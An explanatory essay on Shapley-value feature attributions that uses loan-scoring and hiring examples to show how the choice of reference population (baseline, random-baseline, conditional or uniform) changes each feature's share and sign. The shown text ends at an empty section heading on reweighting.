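# Compared with whom? How the reference population sets the question a Shapley attribution answers

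## What does a Shapley attribution compare a prediction with?

A Shapley attribution explains a single output of a predictive model. A predictive model is a rule, usually one that a computer has fitted to past data, that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, such as a credit score, a probability of illness or an expected price. The attribution takes the difference between the model's number for the case and its number for something else, and divides that difference among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. Somebody has to choose what the case is compared with, and the shares change with that choice.

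Take a lender who scores loan applicants on three features:

score = income (in thousands of dollars) − debt ratio (in percent) + 2 × years of credit history

The lender approves anyone who reaches 50. One applicant has an income of $60,000, a debt ratio of 35 percent and four years of credit history. The score is 60 − 35 + 8 = 33, so the lender declines the application. This applicant is the explained case, called the "explicand" in many papers.

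This formula is short enough that a reader can see how it produced 33 without an attribution method, which makes it useful for checking what the method does. Most models in use are harder to understand. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains that a linear model shows each feature's role in a single coefficient, while a neural network or a large collection of decision trees performs so many operations that inspecting its parameters tells a person very little. Attribution methods are meant for these more complex models.

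### Dividing a payoff among players

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain by acting together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as an answer to a problem of fair division: a group has earned something jointly, so how much should each member receive? Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the payoff that a subset $S$ of them would earn. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

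$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds player $i$'s marginal contribution to the group $S$, which is what the group earns with $i$ minus what it earns without. If the players walk into a room one at a time, with every order of arrival equally likely, the fraction in front is the probability that the people already there when $i$ walks in are exactly the members of $S$. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which $i$'s arrival changes the payoff. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving second after each of the other two players, and 1/3 for arriving last.

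Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which a bill needs 51 votes to pass. One party holds 35 seats and five others hold 13 each. If the parties join a group one at a time, the large party gives the group a majority only when it joins third or fourth. If it joins earlier, the group is still short of 51 seats, and if it joins later, four small parties already hold 52. It joins third or fourth in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the small parties split the remainder at 2/15 each.

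Shapley did not start from marginal contributions. He wrote down four conditions (axioms) that a fair division ought to meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Additivity: if the players play two games, each player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.
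- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.

Shapley then proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The axioms are not all equally compelling morally. Serrano regards additivity as mostly a mathematical convenience, and points out that Young derived the same formula without it in 1985, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Uniqueness is a large part of why the method appeals to people who explain models, since it seems to save them from having to choose between rules.

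### What stands in for an absent feature

When we apply this to a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The difficulty is defining $v(S)$, the payoff when only the features in $S$ are present. A company can open without one employee and still count its profit for the day, but the loan formula without the credit history is 60 − 35 + 2 × (blank), which is not a number. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that most models need every feature to make a prediction, so "removing" a feature requires a convention for what the model receives in its place.

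One could train a separate model for every subset of features, as some early methods did, but twenty features would require more than a million models. Chen and colleagues also object that the separate models are imperfect and unrelated to the original, so their predictions do not really explain the original's.

 Other models learn during training to accept gaps in their input, but that is no help with a model already in use.

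The usual course is to leave the model alone and fill the gap with a value from somewhere else. In the simplest version the value comes from one other record, the reference (papers often say "baseline"). Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call the result a composite input: it takes the features in $S$ from the explained case $x$ and all the others from the reference $r$. In symbols, the composite $z(x, r, S)$ has

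$$z_i = x_i \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad z_i = r_i \text{ if } i \notin S$$

The payoff of a set of features is then the model's output for the composite minus its output for the reference:

$$v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) - f(r)$$

When $S$ is empty, the composite is simply the reference and the payoff is zero. When $S$ contains every feature, the composite is the explained case and the payoff is $f(x) - f(r)$. By the efficiency axiom the shares add up to that last amount:

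$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

The same result follows without the axiom. If we replace the reference's values with the applicant's one at a time, each replacement changes the prediction by some amount, and the changes add up to $f(x) - f(r)$ whatever the order. Averaging over orders does not change this total.

Using zero to mean "no information" can make an attribution depend on how the data are coded, because the coding determines what kind of person the zeros describe. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They explain the prediction for one man twice, each time against a reference of all zeros. When the data code men as 0, the reference is male, like the man himself, and gender receives an attribution of 0. When the data code men as 1, with the model adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the reference is female and gender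 receives −10.

Using an average record avoids this problem, because the attribution no longer depends on the coding. But an average record may contain values that occur nowhere in the data, such as a gender that is half male and half female.

If the explained case and the reference have the same value for a feature, swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so the feature becomes a dummy player and receives zero attribution. For example, our applicant's credit history would receive zero against a reference who also has four years of it, even though the lender's formula gives it a weight of two points a year. A zero can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the two records match on it.

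The other consequence is that the composites may describe people who could not exist. A model that used both age and credit history might have to score a 22-year-old with 30 years of borrowing, and that score would enter the average. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) gives this as the drawback of fixed reference values, because unrealistic inputs can produce misleading attributions.

### The declined applicant and the average applicant

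Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of $50,000, a debt ratio of 40 percent and eight years of credit history. That record scores 50 − 40 + 16 = 26. Three features give eight composites:

| Features taken from the declined applicant | Income, debt ratio, years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50, 40, 8 | 26 |
| income | 60, 40, 8 | 36 |
| debt ratio | 50, 35, 8 | 31 |
| years | 50, 40, 4 | 18 |
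| income, debt ratio | 60, 35, 8 | 41 |
| income, years | 60, 40, 4 | 28 |
| debt ratio, years | 50, 35, 4 | 23 |
| all three | 60, 35, 4 | 33 |

Bringing in the applicant's income raises the score by 10 whichever features are already in place (from 26 to 36, 31 to 41, 18 to 28 or 23 to 33), so the attribution to income is +10. The same procedure gives +5 for the debt ratio, which is five points lower than average, and −8 for credit history, which is four years shorter than average, with each year worth two points. The three attributions add up to +7, the difference between the starting score of 26 and the applicant's score of 33.

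The order in which features were changed made no difference here, because the formula only adds and subtracts, but it matters when features interact. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that cubes the sum of two features, with values 5 and 1 in the explained case and 0 and 0 in the reference. The prediction is 216. If the first feature is changed from its reference value before the second, it accounts for 125 and the second for the remaining 91. In the reverse order, the second accounts for 1 and the first for 215. The Shapley attributions are the averages over the two orders, 170 for the first feature and 46 for the second.

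Many people first meet Shapley attribution through SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which compares a prediction with an average. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their paper discusses three earlier methods that had already applied Shapley values to models. Their contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values met a short list of desirable properties. SHAP values account for the difference between a "base value", the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the features, and the prediction for the explained case. In a linear formula like the lender's, the score of the average applicant equals the average of all applicants' scores, so 26 can also serve as the base value.

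The applicant presumably wants to know why the loan was refused, but the figures +10, +5 and −8 explain only why the applicant scored seven points above the average of 26. An applicant with that average score would also be refused. The calculation does not use the pass mark of 50. If the lender had set the pass mark at 30, the applicant would have received the loan, and all three attributions would be the same.

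The −8 is the figure most likely to mislead, because it looks like a reason for refusal. It means only that the applicant's credit history is shorter than average. With an average credit history, the score would have been 41, still nine points too low for approval.

Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact, and the alternative it is contrasted with the foil. In "why did the lender refuse the loan rather than approve it?", the refusal is the fact and approval is the foil. The foil for the attributions above is a score of 26. Merrick and Taly interpret Shapley attributions in general this way, as explanations of what moves a prediction away from the predictions for the references.

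The axioms do not help choose the foil. They single out one way of dividing a payoff once $v$ is given, and each reference defines a different $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation because researchers have built so many versions of the Shapley value on it. That is a little strong, since the axioms do rule out other ways of splitting the seven points. But they do not justify splitting those seven points when the applicant is asking about the 17 that were missing. Developers have filled in absent features from a single record, a large sample of records, or records that resemble the explained case. Chen and colleagues observe that each version satisfies the axioms for the game it defines.

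## Which comparison does each version of the Shapley value make?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sums up the choice of a reference as the question "Compared to what?". In a Shapley attribution, the payoff $v(S)$ determines the reference because it fixes where the values of the absent features come from.

In baseline Shapley they all come from one reference $r$. The calculation that set the declined applicant against the average applicant was of this kind. Random-baseline Shapley draws the reference from a population $D$ and averages over the draws:

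$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(R)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over references $R$ from $D$. When $D$ is a set of real records, all the absent values in a composite come from the same person, but they may still fit badly with the values from the explained case.

Conditional Shapley avoids the bad fit by using only records that match the explained case on the features in $S$:

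$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a record from the data, and the vertical bar restricts the average to records whose values on $S$ equal those of $x$.

Random-baseline Shapley is also called "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold" Shapley, and conditional Shapley is also called "observational" or "on-manifold" Shapley. The manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in real data, and composite inputs can fall outside it.

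Researchers have also tried artificial populations, and Covert and colleagues list two such methods. IME (2010) draws from a uniform distribution, in which every possible value of a feature is equally likely. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws each absent feature separately from that feature's own distribution in the data, so a composite may combine one person's debt ratio with another's credit history. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, instead draws whole records from the data.

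For the declined applicant with a score of 33, the versions answer these questions:

| Version | Source of the absent values | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one chosen record | Why 33 rather than this other applicant's score? |
| Random-baseline | whole records from a population | Why 33 rather than these applicants' scores, on average over one-to-one comparisons? |
| Separate draws (QII) | each feature's own distribution | Why 33 rather than the scores of applicants pieced together from unrelated people? |
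| Uniform (IME) | all possible values, equally likely | Why 33 rather than the scores of imaginary applicants, for whom an extreme income is as likely as an ordinary one? |
| Conditional | records that match on the present features | How did the expected score move from the average to 33 as we learned the applicant's features? |

Conditional Shapley measures how a guess about the applicant's own score improves as we learn more about the applicant, while the other versions compare the applicant's score with the scores of other records, real or invented. Features are rarely independent in real data, but Sundararajan and Najmi proved that when they are, conditional Shapley coincides with random-baseline Shapley, because matching people on income then tells us nothing about their debts.

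### A population's attribution is an average of single comparisons

Merrick and Taly proved that the attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against its members. Write $v_{x,r}$ for the payoff against the single reference $r$. By the definition above, the population's payoff is the average of these payoffs for every set of features:

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[v_{x,R}(S)\bigr]$$

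The Shapley formula multiplies differences between payoffs by fixed weights, which we can call $w_S$, and adds them up. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \sum_{S} w_S\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[v_{x,R}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{x,R}(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x,R})\bigr]$$

A lender who wants to compare the declined applicant with 1,000 others can therefore run 1,000 baseline calculations and average the results. The separate results are worth keeping, because Merrick and Taly use them to calculate confidence intervals for the average and to cluster the references.

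Random-baseline Shapley also gives zero credit to any feature that the model does not use. Swapping in the reference's value for such a feature never changes the model's output, so the feature gets zero against each reference and zero on average.

### The man who lifts well

Merrick and Taly illustrate the differences with a moving company that uses a model to screen applicants. The model returns 1 (hire) for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who lift poorly, and 10 percent are women who lift poorly. No women who lift well have applied. The case to be explained is a man who lifts well.

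With two yes-or-no features, there are four possible references. Suppose the reference is a woman who lifts poorly. Changing only her sex or only her lifting leaves the output at 0, so whichever feature changes second accounts for the whole rise to 1. Each feature changes second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. If the reference is a woman who lifts well, only sex differs, so sex gets 1. If the reference is a man who lifts poorly, lifting gets 1. If the reference is identical to the explained case, both features get 0.

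Finally, we weight these four results. In the data, 90 percent of applicants are men and 50 percent lift well, so drawing sex and lifting ability separately produces a woman who lifts well 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of the time, although the data contain no such women.

| Reference | Attribution to sex | Attribution to lifting | Weight in the data | Weight under separate draws | Weight under the uniform distribution |
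|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman, lifts poorly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| woman, lifts well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| man, lifts poorly | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| man, lifts well | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Average (sex, lifting)** | | | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.075, 0.475) | (0.375, 0.375) |

For the weights in the data, sex gets 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting gets 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45. The averages in the last row match the figures Merrick and Taly report for Kernel SHAP, QII and IME.

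The model is the same in all three columns, and it never hires a woman. Yet when he is compared with the actual applicants, sex gets a credit of only 0.05, a ninth of the 0.45 that lifting gets. Comparing him with a woman who lifts as well as he does would show the rule most clearly, but that comparison has zero weight because no such woman applied. Most of the applicants who differ from him are men who lift poorly, and lifting separates him from them. These values are a correct answer to why he was chosen over the other applicants, but they would be a poor answer to whether the model discriminates.

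Merrick and Taly find the uniform result the most intuitive here, since the model treats its two requirements alike. But the uniform distribution does badly once features have many possible values. In another of their tests, a model estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the case to explain is an educated person with a surprisingly low estimate. Capital gains receive −0.03 when the person is compared with the actual data, but −0.79, nearly the whole gap, when the comparison uses uniform draws. The person has no capital gains, and neither do more than 90 percent of the people in the data. A uniform draw is almost never exactly zero, so the method compares this person almost entirely with people who have capital gains, even though such people are rare in the data.

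### An average record is a different reference from a population

It is tempting to save effort by averaging the records first and running one baseline calculation against the result. For a linear model this is harmless. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the random-baseline attribution of a linear model as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight in the model and $\mu_i$ its average in the population. For the declined applicant this gives the same +10, +5 and −8 as the average applicant did as a single reference.

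The shortcut fails when features interact. Suppose the model multiplies two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, and the case being explained is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Half the records in the population are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1).

Each feature gets 0.5 when the reference is the record (0, 0) and zero when it is (1, 1), so each averages 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.5, which is the gap between the prediction of 1 and the population's average prediction of 0.5.

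The average record is (0.5, 0.5), and its prediction is 0.25. Raising either feature to 1 increases the prediction to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, and then raising the other increases it to 1, a gain of 0.5. Each feature goes first in half the orders, so each gets the average of the two gains, 0.375, for a total of 0.75. These attributions are 50% larger than before, and they explain the difference from the prediction for a record that resembles nobody in the population.

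Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and the same two records to point out that drawing $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently changes the total divided among the features. Independent draws produce (0, 1) and (1, 0) as often as the two real records, which lowers the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Swapping the two records reverses every sign

If the average applicant's score of 26 is explained with the declined applicant as the reference, the attributions are −10 for income, −5 for the debt ratio and +8 for credit history. These are the earlier figures with their signs reversed. Swapping the applicant and the reference reverses the signs of baseline Shapley attributions for every model, including models with interactions.

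To see why, take any order in which the features change from the reference's values to the explained case's. Running that order backwards leads from the explained case to the reference through the same composites, so each feature's step has the same size and the opposite sign. Every order has exactly one reverse, and all orders carry equal weight. Therefore

$$\phi_i(r \text{ against } x) = -\,\phi_i(x \text{ against } r)$$

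We should want this from a contrastive explanation. "Why did A score higher than B?" and "Why did B score lower than A?" are about the same difference, and a method that attributed it to different features depending on the question would be hard to trust.

The averaging result extends the property to populations. If we explain each member of a population against one applicant and average the attributions, we get the negative of that applicant's attributions against the population. If we explain every member against the whole population, each feature's attributions average to zero, because every pair of records enters the average once in each direction.

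### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a uniqueness result about the model itself rather than the payoff, so they restated Shapley's axioms as conditions on $f$. Dummy, for instance, now requires that a feature receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output. They then added two conditions:

- Affine scale invariance: a change in a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions as they were, provided that the model changes to match.
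- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained case cannot lower its attribution.

Baseline Shapley, they showed, is the only method that meets these two conditions along with efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, leaving aside some minor technical requirements. (Linearity is Shapley's additivity, extended to weighted sums.)

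The proof uses a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint service. The theorem assumes that demands start from zero and that costs never fall as demand grows. To make an arbitrary model fit these assumptions, Sundararajan and Najmi shift each feature so that the reference becomes zero, flip the sign of any feature that is then negative for the explained case, and write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. The theorem determines the attributions for each function, and by linearity, the model's attributions are the difference between them.

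Like Shapley's own axioms, the theorem does not specify the reference $r$. Baseline Shapley satisfies every condition whether the lender's reference is the average applicant, its best customer or a row of zeros. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For example, a lender could choose a reference who shares the applicant's age, so that age receives zero and the explanation concentrates on things the applicant can change. They admit that choosing a reference takes effort, and they suggest random-baseline Shapley when no single record is a clear choice.

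Averaging over a population preserves dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, but it can break symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that adds two features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. When both equal 2 in the explained case, their attributions are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. These differ whenever $p$ and $q$ differ, even though the model treats the features identically.

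Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, do not regard this as a defect. They reply that a value farther from its average contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average prediction, and a value exactly at its average contributes nothing. That seems right when the comparison is with a population, because the features play equal parts in the model but their values are not equally unusual.

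### How conditional Shapley narrows its comparison

Sundararajan and Najmi describe conditional Shapley as a process of elimination. It starts with every record in the data and their average prediction, then takes the features in some order. Each step removes the records that differ from the explained case on the next feature and credits that feature with the resulting change in the average prediction. After the last step, only records identical to the explained case remain. Averaging each feature's credits over all orders gives its attribution.

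For the moving company, the process starts from an average of 0.5. If sex comes first, the women drop out, the average rises to 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556, and lifting raises it the rest of the way to 1. If lifting comes first, the poor lifters drop out and only men who lift well remain, so the average rises to 1 and sex adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting.

If the company instead uses a cruder model that hires every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift, the average prediction is 0.9. Learning that the applicant is a man raises it to 1, and so does learning that the applicant lifts well, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Conditional Shapley therefore gives each feature 0.05, although the model ignores lifting. Random-baseline Shapley gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Merrick and Taly object that the conditional figures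 would mislead anyone checking for bias, because the model appears to rely equally on both features when it uses only sex.

No weighting of references could produce that 0.05 for lifting, because its attribution is zero against every single reference. The averaging result does not carry over to conditional Shapley, since its proof needs the same population of references for every set $S$, and conditional Shapley changes the population whenever a feature joins the set. Conditional Shapley satisfies the dummy axiom only with respect to the conditional game, where lifting is not a dummy because knowing its value improves the guess of the model's output, even though the model itself does not use lifting.

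Elimination also works poorly with features such as exact income, for which hardly any two people have the same value. If each of the explained case's values is unique in the data, the first feature in any order eliminates everybody else and is credited with the whole gap. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features receive equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional Shapley gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

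### What defenders say conditional Shapley is for

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treat absent features as unknown. They argue that the payoff should be as close to the model's prediction for a person as the known features allow. The average prediction conditional on those features has the smallest expected squared error. Random-baseline Shapley doesn't use the information that known features give about the others, so it may score the 22-year-old as if they had been borrowing for 30 years.

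Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP with the conditional average. That average is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP draws values for the absent features without regard to the present ones, as if all features were independent. Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong even for a linear model, and in their simulations other approximations are more accurate. They measure error against the conditional values, so the simulations show how far Kernel SHAP is from those values but don't establish that they are the right target.

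Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional attributions on different grounds. They argue that these attributions track the information a feature carries, whether or not the formula uses it. Suppose a person's other features together reveal the person's sex. A developer can then replace sex in the formula with a calculation from those features, without changing any real person's prediction. Random-baseline Shapley then gives sex an attribution of zero, while conditional Shapley gives it the same attribution under both formulas.

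They tested this on census data. After training a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, they trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network's predictions matched the original's on 98.5 percent of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the random-baseline attribution to sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions stayed similar. The zero correctly shows that the altered network no longer responds to the sex field, but it is poor evidence that the network treats men and women differently from before. The conditional attribution has its own limitation, because we cannot tell from it whether the network is using sex in disguise or just using a feature on which men and women happen to differ. In the men-only hiring model, it makes the opposite error by giving a harmless feature half the credit for a discriminatory rule.

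Frye and colleagues' other main complaint is that the composites can be unrealistic, and the output of a model trained on realistic inputs may be arbitrary on them. They demonstrated the problem with artificial records of 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers with perfect accuracy, and it was known in advance that those five features should receive the five largest attributions. Random-baseline Shapley failed to rank them as the top five in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most. Conditional Shapley made far fewer errors. Random-baseline Shapley made more because it mixes values from different records, and mixing two ordinary records with different hidden values creates an outlier.

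Janzing and colleagues take the opposite side. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that somebody types into the model. In the world, income and debt may influence each other, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. Setting one input by hand leaves the others as they were, so the absent inputs should come from their usual joint distribution with no matching. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than observed,

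$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr]$$

with $Y$ as the model's output. This is the random-baseline payoff, apart from the constant that both versions subtract, and nobody needs to know what causes what in the world to calculate it. On this view Kernel SHAP's approximation was right all along, and the attempts to make it more faithful to the conditional definition made it worse.

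*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) advises against conditional Shapley whenever features correlate, arguing that it equates correlation with causation. This objection holds if a reader takes an attribution as the effect of changing a feature, but it does not apply to Frye and colleagues, who claim only to measure information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and notes that some researchers see giving credit to a feature the model does not use as a merit.

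Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose choosing between random-baseline Shapley, which is "true to the model", and conditional Shapley, which is "true to the data", according to the purpose of the explanation. The two differ when features are correlated. In one of their examples, the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature averages 0, and each feature equals 1 in the explained case. Random-baseline Shapley gives the features 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ correlate, conditional Shapley shifts credit from $x_3$ to $x_2$, and both attributions approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Conditional Shapley likewise gave credit to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality that used waist circumference but not body mass index.

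Chen, Janizek and colleagues then tested each version on a task that ought to suit it. To test explanations of the model, they ranked each loan applicant's features by attribution and reset the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the random-baseline ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the random-baseline attribution is exactly the change that resetting a feature to its average produces. To test explanations of the data, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley spread the credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Fitting a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes also helped.

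Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, likewise calls each version "the right answer to a different question". Random-baseline Shapley suits an auditor who wants to know everything a model has learned, including how it treats people who could not exist. Conditional Shapley suits someone who does not want to judge a model on inputs it will never receive. Watson adds a causal version for planning actions. For example, more education may also raise income, and so change the prediction both directly and through income. This version requires knowledge of the real causes, which is seldom complete. Watson calls it "interventional", but other researchers use that word for random-baseline Shapley, so the label alone does not identify the method.

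Researchers disagree about which version is standard. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, treat conditional Shapley as the standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and used in the most common software, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls it the most common version.

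Computing time may be part of the reason for the software's choice. Conditional Shapley requires estimating the conditional average for every set of features, and one census dataset with 14 features has 16,384 sets. On that dataset, Olsen and Christensen report that tree-based estimates took about 35 days and a pre-trained neural network took three days on faster hardware. Draws that ignored the present features took about 70 minutes.

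## When does changing the reference reverse the sign of an attribution?

The declined applicant's income received +10 points and the debt ratio +5 in the comparison with the average applicant. Both turn negative when the lender compares the same person with people who got the loan. Suppose the approved applicants average $70,000 in income, a debt ratio of 25 percent and ten years of credit history. The just-passing applicants, whose scores are at or slightly above the pass mark of 50, average $62,000 in income, a debt ratio of 30 percent and ten years of history. The declined applicant has $60,000, 35 percent and four years, for a score of 33.

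| Reference population | Average score | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 26 | +10 | +5 | −8 | +7 |
| Approved applicants | 65 | −10 | −10 | −12 | −32 |
| Just-passing applicants | 52 | −2 | −5 | −12 | −19 |

Every figure follows from the rule for linear models, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The weight $\beta_i$ comes from the lender's formula, so it is the same in all three rows. The sign can therefore change only when the population's average $\mu_i$ moves from one side of the applicant's value to the other. That value is $60,000 for income and 35 percent for the debt ratio. The attribution for credit history would change sign only against a population that averages less than four years, and all three populations here average at least that.

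The rows are consistent because the applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a feature looks "protective" against rejection when the references are the model's training data.

The −2 for income is close enough to zero that chance in sampling could reverse its sign. Suppose incomes among just-passing applicants have a standard deviation of $20,000 and the lender uses a random sample of 100 of them. The sample average then has a standard error of $2,000, so about one sample in six would average below $60,000 and give income a positive attribution. A larger sample makes this reversal less likely, but it doesn't prevent the reversal between all applicants and approved applicants because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains, a different background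 dataset changes the distribution that the software is approximating.

### Zero is a reference too

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that multiplying each weight in a linear score by the applicant's value explains the score correctly only if the reference is a record of zeros. This calculation, which doesn't state a reference, gives +60 for income, −35 for the debt ratio and +8 for credit history. If the reference is the average applicant, credit history gets −8 instead.

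A developer can switch from a reference of zeros to the average record without noticing. Many developers standardise their data before fitting a model, which includes subtracting each feature's average, so a record of zeros becomes the average record. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that even methods with no visible reference have one. For example, multiplying each input by the model's slope implies a reference of zeros, which for standardised climate data means the long-term average climate. With the loan data, under a default setting of "all zeros", the applicant's four years of history would count in their favour before standardisation and against them afterwards, although the model's predictions would be identical.

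The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an even simpler case. A model adds four features, which equal 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against references drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, each feature averages 5, so subtracting the average gives −4, −3, −2 and −1. Every sign reverses, and the feature with the largest attribution now has the smallest in magnitude. The paper presents zeros as the accurate way to exclude a feature from a linear model. I don't think zero is neutral just because it deletes a feature's term from the sum. Deleting the debt term from the lender's formula treats the applicant as someone with no debts, who is an unusually good borrower.

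### If the model always rises with a feature

The linear rule is a special case of one that holds for many complex models. In baseline Shapley, the attribution to feature $i$ is a weighted sum of differences

$$f(\text{composite with } x_i) - f(\text{same composite with } r_i)$$

and the two inputs in each difference match on everything except feature $i$. Suppose the model's output never falls when feature $i$ rises, whatever the other features are. If the applicant's value is above the reference's, every difference is zero or positive. The weights are positive too, so the attribution cannot be negative. If the applicant's value is below the reference's, the attribution cannot be positive. For a feature that never raises the output, such as the debt ratio, the signs are the other way round. The features may interact as strongly as they like, provided the direction of the effect never changes.

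Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, prove a version of the rule that needs no numerical order, so it also applies to words. It holds whenever replacing the reference's value with the explained case's value never lowers the output. They used FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text, and scored the tone from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings scored about 0.94, and a neutral reference sentence scored −0.04. The word "strong" received an attribution of 0.95, nearly all of the difference between the two scores.

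In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on simulated credit-card data. They forced its predicted risk of default to only rise or only fall as each of six of the ten features increased. They compared two declined applicants with one acceptable reference. On the six constrained features, both applicants were at least as risky as the reference, and all the attributions were zero or positive. The unconstrained features did not follow this pattern. For example, the share of open cards with more than half the credit limit in use was 0.501 for the reference and higher for both applicants, at 0.577 and 0.525, yet one attribution was +0.012 and the other −0.024.

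A population may contain references on both sides of the explained case, and then the fixed direction does not settle the sign. Nor does the average value of the feature, unless the model is linear. For a model that adds up separate functions $g_i$ of each feature, Nair and colleagues give the attribution against one reference as $g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$. Averaging this over a population gives

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(R_i)\bigr]$$

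The sign depends on the function's average over the references, and an applicant can be above that average while being below the average of the feature. Suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income up to $65,000, and two references earn $40,000 and $100,000. Their average income, $70,000, is higher than the applicant's $60,000. But the applicant scores 20 points more than the first and only five fewer than the second, so income gets an attribution of +7.5, the average of those differences.

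### What reweighting can and cannot do

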